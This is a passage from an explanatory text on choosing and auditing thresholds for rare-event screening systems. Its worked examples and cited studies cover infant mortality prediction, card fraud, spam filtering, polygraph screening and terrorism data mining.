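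Foo and Chang (2026), in *Sequential Certification of Threshold Decisions in Rare-Event Risk Prediction*, provide an example. Their model estimates a baby's risk of dying within a year from twelve facts known at birth, such as birth weight. They tested it on 100,000 American births from 2014, including 561 babies who died. With an illustrative threshold of 5%, it flagged about 1,426 babies, of whom 281 died. At this threshold a true positive is worth 19 false positives, so

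net benefit = (281 − 1,145/19) / 100,000 = 0.0022.

That is as good as flagging 221 of the babies who died and no others. Flagging every baby would score −0.047.

The area under this model's ROC curve was 0.85, compared with 0.92 for the RARE25 winner. But at the 90% setting, with the realistic mix, the RARE25 winner raised about 28 false alarms for each abnormal image it found. If a true positive were worth 19 false alarms there too, using the RARE25 winner at that setting would be worse than not using it.

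The Brier score, the average squared error of the stated probabilities, seems to avoid choosing a threshold altogether. Critics in medicine have objected that it gives weight to thresholds no doctor would consider, and have recommended net benefit instead. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, reconcile the two measures. Let a false positive cost c and a miss 1 − c, which makes c the right threshold. With base rate b, true positive rate t and false positive rate f at that threshold, the expected cost per person is

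R(c) = c(1 − b)f + (1 − c)b(1 − t),

and net benefit equals b − R(c)/(1 − c). At any one threshold, then, the model with the higher net benefit is also the one with the lower expected cost. The Brier score is proportional to the average of R(c) over all values of c from 0 to 1.

The remedy is to average only over the range of thresholds that people consider plausible. To do this, an analyst raises every predicted probability below the range to its lower end and lowers every one above the range to its upper end. The analyst then calculates the Brier score, subtracts the score that perfect predictions would get after the same adjustment, and divides by the width of the range.

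The choice of threshold range can change which model looks best. Doctors can offer the drug tamoxifen to women at high risk of breast cancer, but recommended risk thresholds vary from 1.66% to 3%. Flores and colleagues compared four models, one of which they had tuned to a threshold of 2%. The tuned model had the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.042 against 0.026 for the others, but within that range its score was 18% better than theirs. Like net benefit, this method assumes that the user treats the model's probabilities as accurate. When staff can check only a fixed number of cases, Flores and colleagues recommend measuring performance among the top-ranked cases instead.

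### How much data a tiny error rate takes

Suppose a developer runs a system on n harmless cases and it flags none of them. If the true false positive rate is f, the probability of this result is (1 − f)ⁿ, or about e^(−nf). The probability falls to 5% when nf is about 3, so the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is at most 3/n. The developer would therefore need about 300,000 harmless cases without a false alarm to show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 100,000.

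With one false alarm, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the test requires about 474,000 cases. Even a good system can easily fail the test. One with a true rate of 1 in 200,000 has only a 22% chance of producing no false alarms in 300,000 cases.

*Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for AI agents that spend money, applies this rule to a detector that raised no false alarms in 80 legitimate cases. It reports a false positive rate of at most 3.8% rather than zero. The rule also requires independent cases, so 300,000 video frames of the same 50 people would provide little evidence of how often the system flags strangers.

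When nearly all cases are harmless, a developer can estimate the false positive rate without labeling any cases, by running the system on live cases without acting on its flags and measuring the share flagged. If only one case in 10,000 is a target, that share will be within 0.01 percentage points of the false positive rate.

Measuring misses is harder because it requires known targets. If a system catches all of 300 known targets, its miss rate is probably below 1%. But at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a random sample would need about three million cases to contain 300 targets. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) makes the same point about scanning records of AI tests for flaws. Developers often use targets from past investigations instead, but somebody managed to catch those, so the system may do worse on targets that nobody has caught.

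Foo and Chang set a stricter standard, testing whether there was enough data to tell which side of the 5% threshold each kind of baby was on. They gave their model data on up to 300,000 births, including 1,660 deaths, and checked its margins of error at planned stages. Under a rule that considered all babies together, the model was ready after 141,345 births, because most babies' risk is clearly below 5%. But among the kinds of baby that might be above the threshold, 57% still could not be placed on either side. After all 300,000 births, 41% still could not, although the area under the ROC curve had hardly changed.

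Foo and Chang require the margins to hold for 4,000 kinds of baby at all 18 stages at once, which makes them about two and a half times as wide as ordinary 95% margins. They have reason to be this strict, because in a simulation with 40 kinds of patient and 20 stages, ordinary margins led to at least one unjustified conclusion 76% of the time. A hospital that can tolerate some wrong referrals could reasonably accept a less strict standard. Even the wide margins are reliable only if the model has the right form. When Foo and Chang left a relevant term out of the model in another simulation, every run that passed the test included at least one wrong decision.

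### The price of missing almost nothing

An operator who wants to miss almost no targets could set the threshold at the lowest score among the N known targets. The next target would still have a 1/(N + 1) chance of scoring below it. Guaranteeing a miss rate well below 1/N therefore requires an assumption about unseen targets.

Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen (2026), in *Extreme Binary Classification*, use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records such as the highest flood in a century. They assume that the most extreme scores follow a standard pattern, and use it to estimate how much further to move the threshold. They tested this on 284,807 card payments, of which 492 were fraudulent. Each test used a fifth of the data, with about 98 frauds and 56,900 legitimate payments:

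| Method | Frauds missed | Legitimate payments left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme value threshold | 0.2 | 4,919 (9%) |
| Neyman-Pearson cap on misses | 0.7 | 12,196 (21%) |
| Logistic regression with a heavy penalty for misses | 7.9 | 54,573 (96%) |

The extreme value threshold catches about eight more frauds than the penalised logistic regression but flags nearly 50,000 more legitimate payments, or about 6,400 for each extra fraud. That might be acceptable if a flag led to a cheap automatic check, but no bank could phone 91% of its honest customers. Gruffaz and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are difficult and sometimes impossible to verify. A single legitimate payment mislabelled as fraud can also move the threshold a long way.

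### Finding the misses

Once a system is running, staff usually check only the cases it flags. These checks measure the system's precision but not how many targets it misses. Some misses are discovered anyway, as when cardholders report fraud weeks later, but many never are.

A system can have a low false positive rate and still miss many of its targets. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) examines an AI system that labels job adverts as remote or not. The system's false positive rate was below 1%, yet it missed 50% of the remote jobs in the lowest-paid fifth and 59% in the highest-paid fifth.

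Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that checking only flagged cases can never put a useful limit on the misses. Even if every unflagged case were a target, staff who check only the flagged cases would get the same results.

Staff can estimate how many targets a system misses by checking a random sample of unflagged cases. Suppose a system screens a million cases and flags 5,000, of which 400 turn out to be targets. Staff then check 10,000 of the 995,000 unflagged cases at random and find three targets. The estimated number of misses is 995,000 × 3/10,000, or about 300, so the true positive rate is about 400/700, or 57%. Because the sample contained only three misses, the 95% interval for the total number of misses runs from about 60 to 870, and the interval for the true positive rate runs from about 31% to 87%.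 If staff had found no targets in the sample, they could have concluded only that the true positive rate was probably at least 57%.

When targets are rare, an audit that finds no missed targets can therefore be weak evidence that the system catches most of them. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari calculate that finding no targets among 299 unflagged cases shows, with 95% confidence, that at most 1% of unflagged cases are targets. If only 1% of all cases are targets, the system could meet that bound while missing almost all of them. Even if an audit showed that missed targets make up at most 0.5% of all cases, the system could still be missing half of the targets. They also show that an audit, however it is designed, needs on the order of N₀/m checks to rule out m misses among N₀ unflagged cases.

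Sampling more heavily where misses are likely can still make the estimate more precise. In the example, staff could check one in four of the cases just below the threshold and one in 200 of the rest. Each target they found would then count as four misses in the first group and 200 in the second. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a daily version of this method at Pinterest, an image-sharing site. Pinterest samples widely seen and risky-looking items more heavily, then corrects for this when estimating what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. The results correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports, so counting complaints would be a poor substitute.

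Mistakes by the checkers matter too. Dobi and colleagues point out that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the checker wrongly condemns 0.1% of acceptable content, about half of the violations it finds will be false. They give a correction:

true share = (measured share − f) / (t − f),

where t and f are the checker's own true and false positive rates. If the staff in the example catch every target but wrongly identify one harmless case in 10,000, the estimated number of misses falls from about 300 to 200.

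Random checks take labour and also intrude on the privacy of people who are nearly all innocent. Reading 10,000 private conversations to count the cases a chatbot company missed would be a serious intrusion. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also warn that if developers use the misses they find to improve the system, they need a new sample to test the improved version.

### When a threshold goes stale

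A threshold can miss its target error rate from the first day. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, developers set a threshold to block 1% of legitimate sessions, but in three repeat runs it blocked 0.9%, 1.9% and 1.5%. Many legitimate sessions shared the highest score, so no useful threshold could keep the rate below 1%.

Other problems develop over time. The base rate may change, as when a disease becomes less common. Harmless people may change their behaviour, for instance by shopping abroad more. Adversaries may learn what the system looks for and avoid it. Here is what each kind of change could do to a system using the low threshold in the example of 10,000 people:

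| Change | Flags | Precision | Targets missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 585 | 15% | 10 |
| Targets become half as common | 543 | 8% | 5 |
| Half of the targets it used to catch now evade it | 540 | 8% | 55 |
| The false positive rate doubles | 1,080 | 8% | 10 |

A jump in the number of flags suggests that harmless cases have started to look more suspicious. A fall in precision with a steady number of flags is harder to interpret, because it could mean that there are fewer targets or that more of them are escaping detection. The flagged cases look almost the same either way, so only a random check of unflagged cases can show which has happened. Fewer targets may be good news and require only an adjustment to the probabilities, while evasion calls for new kinds of evidence.

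Operators can also watch for changes in the distribution of scores and for predicted probabilities that no longer match outcomes. Pinterest's system alerts staff when the measured share of violations changes from one week to the next by more than chance would explain. Staff then rerun the labelling on the same items and have experts review those that most affect the measured share, since an apparent rise in violations may be an error by the AI that labels the items.

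### What an operator should publish

An outsider needs at least the following to judge a screening system:

- what counts as a case and as a target, and how many cases the system screened in the period;
- the threshold, and the date of any change to it or to the model;
- the number of flags, how many of them staff checked, and how many turned out to be right, wrong or impossible to settle;
- the number of unflagged cases that staff checked, how they chose them, and how many targets they found;
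- who decided whether a case was a target, and how often those people or systems make mistakes;
- what happened to the people flagged, including how many complained and how many complaints succeeded.

Most of the important rates can be calculated from a few of these counts. In the audit example, the operator would publish five counts: a million cases, 5,000 flags, 400 correct flags, 10,000 random checks and three misses. These give a precision of 8%, a false positive rate of about 0.46%, a base rate of about 0.07% and a true positive rate of about 57%, though this last figure has a wide margin of error. A true positive rate alone would not be enough, because it varies with the review budget. One fraud detection system in *Agentic Commerce Bench* caught 26% of its targets with a review budget of 1% and 69% with a budget of 20%.

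Official reporting can fall short of this. A European Commission report on companies that scan private messages for child sexual abuse material covers the volume of data, the number of cases found, users' complaints and the "number and ratios of errors (false positives)", according to its table of contents on EU Monitor. That heading omits false negatives. The Commission followed it with another *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025). In *Chat control evaluation report*, Patrick Breyer, a campaigner against the scanning, quotes the Commission as admitting that "available data are insufficient" to judge whether the scanning is proportionate.

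## Card fraud and spam

Banks and email providers both screen enormous numbers of cases, but false negatives are the more serious error in fraud detection, while false positives are more serious in spam filtering. A missed fraud can cost hundreds of dollars and a wrongly declined payment usually costs a few, so a bank should act on fairly weak suspicion. A spam message in the inbox wastes a few seconds, but a legitimate email that gets filtered out could be a job offer, so a spam filter should be nearly certain before it removes anything.

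### How rare card fraud is

The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank collect fraud figures from payment companies across the European Economic Area. Their *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* counts 17.06 million fraudulent payments among the 111.05 billion made with European cards in 2024, or about one in 6,500.

| Card payments in 2024 | Fraud as a share of the number | Fraud as a share of the value |
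|---|---|---|
| All | 0.015% | 0.033% |
| Remote, mostly online | 0.068% | 0.091% |
| In person | 0.003% | 0.007% |

Fraud made up a larger share of card payments by value than by number because the average fraudulent payment was €76 and the average payment €36. Remote payments made up 18% of the total but 83% of the fraud, so a single base rate for all card payments would be far too low for remote payments and far too high for the rest.

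American rates are higher. According to the Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)*, fraud accounted for 0.176% of the value of debit card payments in 2023, up from 0.078% in 2011. As a share of the number of payments, the rate was 0.12% on the type of network that carries most debit payments and 0.03% on the other main type. These figures cover only card issuers with more than $10 billion in assets. Business Quarter's *UK card fraud losses rise to £594.9m* (2026) gives British losses for 2025 but no rate. Payments made without presenting the card accounted for 71% of those losses.

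The European figures count only frauds that went through, so the base rate of fraud among the payments a bank screens is higher. If banks stop half of all attempts, a successful fraud rate of 0.015% means that 0.03% of payments are attempted frauds.

### A threshold for each amount

A bank that misses a fraud loses roughly the amount of the payment, so the cost of a miss differs from case to case. If wrongly declining a customer costs $5 and the payment is for a dollars, the cost-ratio formula gives a threshold of

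5 / (5 + a).

The bank should decline a $20 payment if the probability of fraud is above 20%, and a $500 payment if it is above about 1%. At a probability of 5%, it should approve the $20 payment and decline the $500 one, although 19 out of 20 customers whose payments have that probability of fraud are honest.

More realistic costs change the curve. In Probabl's worked example, the card operator earns a 2% commission on each genuine payment, loses €10 when it refuses one, and loses the amount plus €20 when it accepts a fraud. The threshold is then

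(10 + 0.02a) / (30 + 1.02a).

The threshold starts at 33% for tiny payments and falls to 9% at €100 and 3.7% at €500. It never drops below 2%, because the commission at stake grows with the payment.

Probabl tested several thresholds on half of the 284,807 card payments that Gruffaz and colleagues also used. Accepting every payment would have earned €216,525, and perfect foresight €251,032. A logistic regression earned €235,235 with the default threshold of 50% and €238,123 with a single tuned threshold of 3%. Recalibrating the probabilities and varying the threshold by payment amount gave the best result, €238,588, though the model with the default threshold had already achieved most of that gain over accepting everything. The same recalibrated model with one fixed threshold earned only €260 less. That difference is smaller than the cost of missing two average frauds, and with 246 frauds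 in the test half, it could easily be luck.

Online shops have a further option, which is to hold an order while a person looks into it. Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, describe how Amazon's system decides when to do so. Let v be the price of the order, s the probability of fraud, m the profit margin and d the share of the price lost if the order is fraudulent. An investigation costs c, and f is the cost of annoying an honest customer. Passing the order has an expected profit of (1 − s)vm − svd, and investigating it has one of −c − (1 − s)f. Passing is better when

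s < (vm + c + f) / [v(m + d) + f].

In an invented example, a retailer that flags a genuine order loses its 10% margin and another $5 through customer annoyance, a missed fraud loses 90% of the order's value, and each investigation costs $3. The retailer should flag a $20 order when the probability of fraud exceeds 40%, and a $500 order when it exceeds 11.5%. Orders under $3.33 should always pass, because investigating one costs more than the fraud would.

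This formula assumes that investigating an honest order always loses the profit on it. If honest orders still ship after investigation, vm drops out of both the numerator and the denominator, and the threshold for the $500 order falls to 1.8%. For expensive goods, the share of honest buyers who give up while waiting therefore matters more than the investigator's wages.

The right threshold also depends on whose losses count. According to the Federal Reserve, merchants bore 49.9% of American debit card fraud losses in 2023, card issuers 28.3% and cardholders 21.8%. An issuer that expects to bear 28.3% of a $500 fraud and counts only its own losses would set its threshold at 3.4% instead of 1%. Merchants and cardholders would pay for most of the extra fraud.

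### False declines

A false decline is a genuine payment that a bank or shop refuses as suspected fraud. The customer may buy from a competitor instead and use another card from then on. *Enhancing Customer Contact Efficiency with Graph Neural Networks* (2025) lists frustration, complaints and a sense of insecurity among the effects of repeated false flags. These effects are hard to price, so the $5 above is a placeholder for a figure each bank has to estimate.

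*Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (Wedge, Kanter and colleagues, 2017) cites industry estimates that one in five payments flagged as fraud is fraudulent, and that about one customer in six had a valid payment declined in the past year. Even a very low false positive rate can produce the second figure. Suppose that 300 of every million payments are attempted frauds and that a bank catches half of them. If one flag in five is correct, the 150 correct flags come with 600 false ones, a false positive rate of 0.06%. A customer who makes 300 payments a year then has a 16.5% chance of at least one false decline, or about one in six.

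The paper also mentions false positive rates of 10 to 15%. Those cannot be shares of genuine payments, because a 10% rate would produce more than 600 false flags for each fraud caught. They may be shares of customers.

Wedge and colleagues had access to about 904 million real payments from BBVA, a Spanish bank, made over roughly three years, and could match 111,897 of them to a report of card fraud. They kept all of the roughly 9.5 million payments on the 34,378 cards with fraud and on 36,848 randomly chosen cards without it. They then used software to generate 237 features for each payment, many of which summarized the card's history, such as its average payment. Finally, they trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict fraud from these features.

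Wedge and colleagues tested a fraud-detection model on 1.852 million payments that it had not seen. It produced 155,870 fewer false positives than the bank's existing system, a reduction of 54%. They estimated the saving at €190,000, or about €1.20 for each false positive avoided. When they updated the historical features only once every 35 days, precision improved by the same amount, but the saving fell to €123,000.

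The relative improvement is more informative than the absolute error rates, because the test sample was unrepresentative. Frauds made up 1.2% of it, roughly 90 times their share of the full records, and criminals had used half of the cards. The figures imply that the old system wrongly flagged about 16% of the test payments and the new one about 7%, rates that no bank could tolerate across all its business.

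### Asking the customer

Instead of declining a doubtful payment, the bank can often ask the customer to confirm it by text message or in an app, which makes a false positive much cheaper. Suppose a check costs 30 cents per genuine payment on average, counting the few customers who give up, and stops 90% of frauds. Checking is better than accepting when 0.9 × a × p is more than 0.30 × (1 − p). Declining outright is better than checking only when the expected loss from frauds that pass the check, 0.1 × a × p, is more than the extra harm to honest customers, $4.70 × (1 − p).

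| Payment | Decline above, if no check exists | Check above | Decline above, if a check exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 20% | 1.6% | 70% |
| $100 | 4.8% | 0.33% | 32% |
| $500 | 1.0% | 0.07% | 8.6% |

The bank now inconveniences many more customers but refuses far fewer. For a $500 payment, the threshold for a check is about the same as the average fraud rate for remote payments in Europe, so on these assumptions even an ordinary-looking online purchase of that size is worth checking.

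European rules generally require "strong customer authentication" for electronic payments, meaning at least two separate proofs of identity, such as a password and a code sent to a phone. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets a provider skip this check for a remote payment if its real-time analysis finds no warning sign, such as an abnormal location or malware, and the payment is within a limit that depends on the provider's own fraud rate. In EBA (2017)'s version of the limits, a provider could exempt card payments of up to €100 if its fraud rate was at most 0.13%, up to €250 at 0.06% and up to €500 at 0.01%. Multiplying each limit by its rate gives 13, 15 and 5 cents, so the rule roughly caps the expected loss per payment and is strictest for the largest payments.

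In 2024, fraud made up 0.08 to 0.09% of the value of remote card payments exempted in this way, barely less than the 0.091% for all remote card payments, according to EBA and ECB figures. The risk scores may have been weak, or criminals may have learned which payments would not be checked.

Within the European Economic Area, authenticated card payments had half the fraud rate of unauthenticated ones. This comparison does not measure the effect of authentication, because providers choose which payments to exempt. Among bank transfers, authenticated payments had the higher fraud rate, which the EBA and ECB attribute to providers applying authentication to the riskier payments.

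### Too few investigators and late reports

When investigators cannot review every flagged payment, they should rank payments by expected loss rather than by probability of fraud alone. A $20 payment with a 50% chance of fraud has an expected loss of $10, while a $500 payment with a 5% chance has an expected loss of $25, so the $500 payment should come first. *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) points out that if every review costs the same, that cost determines where to stop reviewing but does not change the order.

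Butler and colleagues object to ranking orders only by price times probability of fraud, because expensive orders would almost always be investigated. A $5,000 order with a 0.5% chance of fraud has an expected loss of $25, but 199 out of 200 such customers are honest, and they are probably the ones a shop least wants to annoy. Amazon's formula includes the cost of annoying them. Its system also computes a range of good settings in advance, so that managers can switch when the number of investigators changes.

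Training methods can also reduce the harm from false positives. In *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection*, where reviewers could check 1% of payments, the genuine payments flagged by an ordinary model averaged $368. Giving frauds extra weight in training reduced the average to $235, though there were still about 3,500 false positives. Making that weight depend on the payment amount brought no further reduction.

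Banks also learn about many frauds late. Cardholders may notice a strange payment only when they read their statement, and European law gives them up to 13 months to report one. Until they report it, the bank's records show the fraud as a genuine payment. Suppose 5% of a certain kind of $100 payment is fraudulent, but customers have reported only 60% of those frauds when the bank trains its model. The model will learn a fraud probability of 3%. If the bank's threshold for declining a payment is 4.8%, it will accept these payments when it should decline them.

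Waiting for customers to report fraud corrects the labels but leaves the model out of date, which is a problem when criminals keep changing their methods. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2018), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, studied this problem using more than 75 million payments. Investigators' verdicts arrive quickly but cover only flagged cards, while customers' reports cover all cards but arrive late. They found that training a separate model on each type of label and combining the two worked better than mixing all the labels together.

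The bank's decisions also affect what it can learn. If it declines a payment and the customer never calls, it may not find out whether the payment was genuine. Texting the customer to check usually settles the question within minutes, so these checks provide training data as well as protection.

Butler and colleagues describe fraudsters who probe a system to find the threshold at which it would investigate, then place orders just below it. Amazon's model therefore gives new cases more weight the closer they are to the threshold. The weight is βe^(−αD), where D is the distance from the threshold and engineers choose α and β by trial.

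### Why a lost letter is worse than an advertisement

Recipients can see and delete any spam that gets past a filter. But if the filter deletes a genuine email, the recipient doesn't know it was sent and the sender assumes it arrived, so nobody corrects the mistake. The recipient could miss anything from a newsletter to a court date. By contrast, a customer whose card payment is wrongly declined notices at once.

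The early Bayesian filters used high thresholds because losing a genuine message is worse than letting spam through. *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, 1998) describes a naive Bayes filter that classed a message as junk only if its probability of being junk was at least 99.9%. This threshold is right if losing a genuine message is 999 times as bad as letting a spam message through, since 999/(999 + 1) = 0.999.

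In a test on 251 messages, 175 of them junk, a naive Bayes filter that used only words caught 165 of the junk messages and misfiled 5 of the 76 genuine ones. When it also used hand-picked phrases and other clues, such as the type of address the sender used, it caught 172 and misfiled no genuine messages. In another test, closer to real use, the filter caught 36 of 45 junk messages and misfiled 3 of 177 genuine ones, so 3 of its 39 flags were wrong. If the filter's probabilities had been accurate, fewer than one flag in 1,000 should have been wrong, but naive Bayes tends to produce probabilities that are too extreme.

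Androutsopoulos and colleagues (2000), in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, made the cost ratio depend on what the filter does with a flagged message:

| Action | Cost of a false positive, in missed spam messages | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the message | 999 | 99.9% |
| Return it and ask the sender to use another address | 9 | 90% |
| Mark it as probable spam | 1 | 50% |

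The researchers tested the filter on 2,893 messages, of which 481 were spam and 2,412 came from a mailing list for linguists. At a ratio of 999, losing one genuine message counts the same as receiving 999 spam messages, so a single loss makes the filter worse than none, even if it catches all 481. The best version for this ratio caught about 64% of the spam and lost no genuine mail. Other versions did lose some, and the researchers concluded that deletion was too risky without further safeguards.

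The filter lost no genuine messages, but the test was too small to show that the filter is worth using. Catching 306 spam messages is worth the risk only if the filter loses fewer than about one genuine message in 7,900. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 24,000 genuine messages without an error, ten times as many as the test included.

### The junk folder

The usual safeguard today is to move suspicious mail to a junk folder, where a person who is expecting a message can find it and move it back. If people recover nine out of ten misfiled messages with little trouble, misfiling a legitimate message is on average about 100 times as harmful as letting a spam message through, rather than 999 times, and the threshold falls from 99.9% to 99%. The filter can then catch more spam for the same expected harm.

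A spam folder protects against false positives only if people check it. Someone who has to scroll past 500 advertisements to find one legitimate message will soon stop checking, much as Axelsson expected security officers to stop responding to alarms. Gmail also deletes messages from its spam folder after 30 days, so users have limited time to recover a misclassified message.

Email providers refuse the most obvious spam before delivery, send doubtful messages to the junk folder and let the rest through. Refusing a message is harsher than sending it to the junk folder, but a legitimate sender normally gets an error message and can try again. In 2025, Microsoft first planned to use the junk folder for mail from large senders that failed its new identity checks, then decided to reject it.

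The argument for a very high threshold is weaker for phishing messages, which try to steal passwords or money. Missing one may do far more harm than wasting a few seconds of the recipient's time, so the same calculation justifies acting on weaker evidence. A filter can also take a smaller step, such as disabling the links and showing a warning.

### Senders who adapt

A word filter is easy to attack once spammers know how it works. If the odds are a million to one that a message is spam, adding four words that are each ten times as common in genuine mail reduces them to 100 to one, which is low enough to get past a filter that blocks only messages with at least a 99.9% probability of being spam. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, found that adding 150 words or fewer could get half of the blocked spam past two kinds of filter. Attackers who could send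 test messages and see the result needed only 30. The high threshold that protects genuine mail makes the attack easier, because the estimated probability of spam has to fall only slightly below 100% for the message to get through.

Providers have responded by relying more on evidence that is harder to fake, such as who sent a message and how recipients react to the sender's other mail. Google requires anyone who sends more than about 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts to authenticate them, and tells these senders to keep the share of their messages that users report as spam below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%. It began enforcing its rules more strictly in November 2025. Users' reports often arrive within hours, so a mail provider learns about its misses much faster than a bank does. The reports are noisy, though, because some people press the spam button to get rid of a newsletter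 they signed up for.

Large providers publish little about their errors. Google said in September 2025 that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of phishing and malware attempts. This is a true positive rate, and the statement does not include the share of genuine mail that is wrongly filtered, which matters more to users. Google said in 2023 that Gmail was blocking nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. At that volume, a filter that missed one in 1,000 would still let through about 15 million a day.

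### The same error rates on mail and on payments

Spam is common enough for a mediocre filter to be right most of the time. The security company Kaspersky classed about 47% of the world's email as spam in 2024. Suppose one filter screens mail at that base rate and another screens payments of which 0.03% are attempted frauds, and that both catch 95% of their targets and wrongly flag 1% of everything else:

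| Per million cases | Mail | Card payments |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 470,000 | 300 |
| Correct flags | 446,500 | 285 |
| False flags | 5,300 | 9,997 |
| Precision | 98.8% | 2.8% |

To match the mail filter's precision, the fraud system would need a false positive rate of about one in 300,000.

Whether a screening system is worth using depends on what it does with the items it flags, as well as on its precision. If the mail filter deletes what it flags and losing a letter is 999 times as bad as receiving a spam message, its 5,300 false flags do about 12 times as much harm as its correct flags prevent. If it uses a junk folder instead, and people check it often enough to lower the ratio to 9, the correct flags prevent more than nine times as much harm as the false flags cause. If the fraud system declines every payment it flags, it prevents about €21,700 of fraud, at the European average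 of €76 per fraudulent payment, but causes €50,000 of harm, at €5 per false decline. If it sends a text message instead, it prevents about €19,500 of fraud and costs €3,000, at 30 cents per genuine customer, even though 97% of the people it contacts are genuine customers.

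## Searching for rare dangerous people

An agency looking for spies or terrorists cannot resolve a doubtful case by texting the person, as a bank can, and it has far fewer known cases to learn from. Innocent people can also lose their jobs or their freedom when it flags them by mistake. In London, nearly all recent alerts from police cameras that scan crowds for wanted people have identified the right person, even though those cameras also look for a few people among many.

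### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily changes while someone answers questions, and an examiner uses the charts to judge whether the person is lying. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) calculated the expected results at two thresholds if a US agency tested 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. The last three rows below follow from its counts.

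| | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to spare most loyal staff |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| All who fail | 1,606 | 41 |
| All who pass | 8,394 | 9,959 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 0.4% |
| Precision | 0.5% | 4.9% |

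At the first threshold, one in 201 people who fail is a spy. At the second, about one in 20 is, but eight of the ten spies pass and can go on doing damage. The second threshold classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but passing everybody without a test would classify 99.9% correctly.

Both columns assume a test with an accuracy index (the area under its ROC curve) of 0.90. This corresponds to two bell curves of equal width whose centres are about 1.8 standard deviations apart. No threshold on such a test can catch 80% of the spies and also ensure that half of the people who fail it are spies. That would require centres about 4.0 standard deviations apart.

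Moving from the strict threshold to the lenient one catches six more spies and implicates 1,559 more loyal employees, or about 260 for each spy. The lenient threshold is better if missing a spy is more than 260 times as bad as wrongly failing a loyal employee. That is easy to believe if the spy has access to weapons designs and a failed test leads only to a discreet check of the employee's finances, but much harder if the agency dismisses everyone who fails, since that would include 16% of its loyal staff.

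The National Research Council called this choice unacceptable for screening staff at the US Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories. Doctors can tolerate many false positives when a more accurate test follows the first one, but the Council found no such test to follow the polygraph. It advised any agency that used the polygraph at all to treat a failed test only as a reason for a detailed investigation, never as grounds for action against an employee.

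Real polygraph screening is probably less accurate than the example assumes. The Council estimated accuracy from 57 studies of specific incidents, most of them mock crimes. A participant who has "stolen" something in a laboratory knows exactly what the lie is and has little to lose, whereas an employee asked whether they have ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person may not know what counts. Spies also have a strong incentive to learn ways of beating the test, which the Council thought could seriously undermine it.

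A test that rarely detects spies may still discourage them from applying, or frighten some people into confessing. The National Research Council thought the polygraph probably had some value of this kind, but this value depends on people believing the test works. Officials may also believe it works, and so neglect other precautions.

The Department of Energy later cut its screening programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Testing only people in the most sensitive posts makes sense if spies are more common there, because it raises the base rate. But even if 10 of 2,500 employees were spies, four times the share in the Council's example, the lenient threshold would still implicate about 50 loyal employees for each spy it caught.

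### Searching everyone's records for terrorists

Predictive data mining for terrorism would cast a much wider net. Instead of testing an agency's own employees, it would search the whole population's purchases, communications and travel for patterns that suggest someone is planning an attack. Jonas and Harper (2006), in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, argued against it. Jeff Jonas was a data scientist at IBM, and Jim Harper worked on information policy at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Their case can be set out in steps:

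1. A predictive model has to learn from known examples of what it is looking for.
2. Terrorist attacks are too few, and too different from one another, to provide a reliable pattern.
3. Terrorists are so rare that nearly everyone a model flags will be innocent.
4. Checking those people takes investigators away from better leads.
5. Therefore agencies should not search population data for terrorists in this way.

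According to *Data Diver Disses Terror-Mining* (2006), Jonas objected to prediction but did not object to combining records from several databases about people who were already suspects. Jonas and Harper thought the main lesson of the September 11 attacks was that agencies needed to get better at finding and combining information about specific suspects.

The shortage of known attackers makes it hard to tell real warning signs from coincidences. The Spanish bank described earlier had about 112,000 reported frauds on which to train its model. Suppose instead that analysts have detailed records on 20 past attackers and search 10,000 features, each found in 1% of the population, for any that several attackers share. Even if none of the features is related to terrorism, about ten will appear in three or more of the attackers by coincidence. Each of those will seem at least 15 times as common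 among attackers as among everyone else, but none will help to find the next attacker.

Testing the model on other attackers would expose these coincidences, but there are too few attackers to keep many out of the training data. If a model flagged 10 of 20 attackers it was not trained on, its true positive rate could plausibly be from 27% to 73%. Future attackers may also behave differently from past ones. Analysts could get more data by looking for more common crimes that help terrorists, such as forging documents. That may be worth doing, but the model would then mostly find forgers rather than attackers.

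Harper (2007) also objected on grounds of fairness, telling the US Senate that false positives would expose law-abiding Americans to investigation because of "entirely lawful and innocent behavior". Taipale (2007) told the same hearing that counterterrorism needed predictive tools, and argued that technical safeguards, such as tamper-proof records of who had looked at what, could work with legal ones to control the searches. Such safeguards may prevent abuse, but they don't make a weak pattern better at finding terrorists.

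### From 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100

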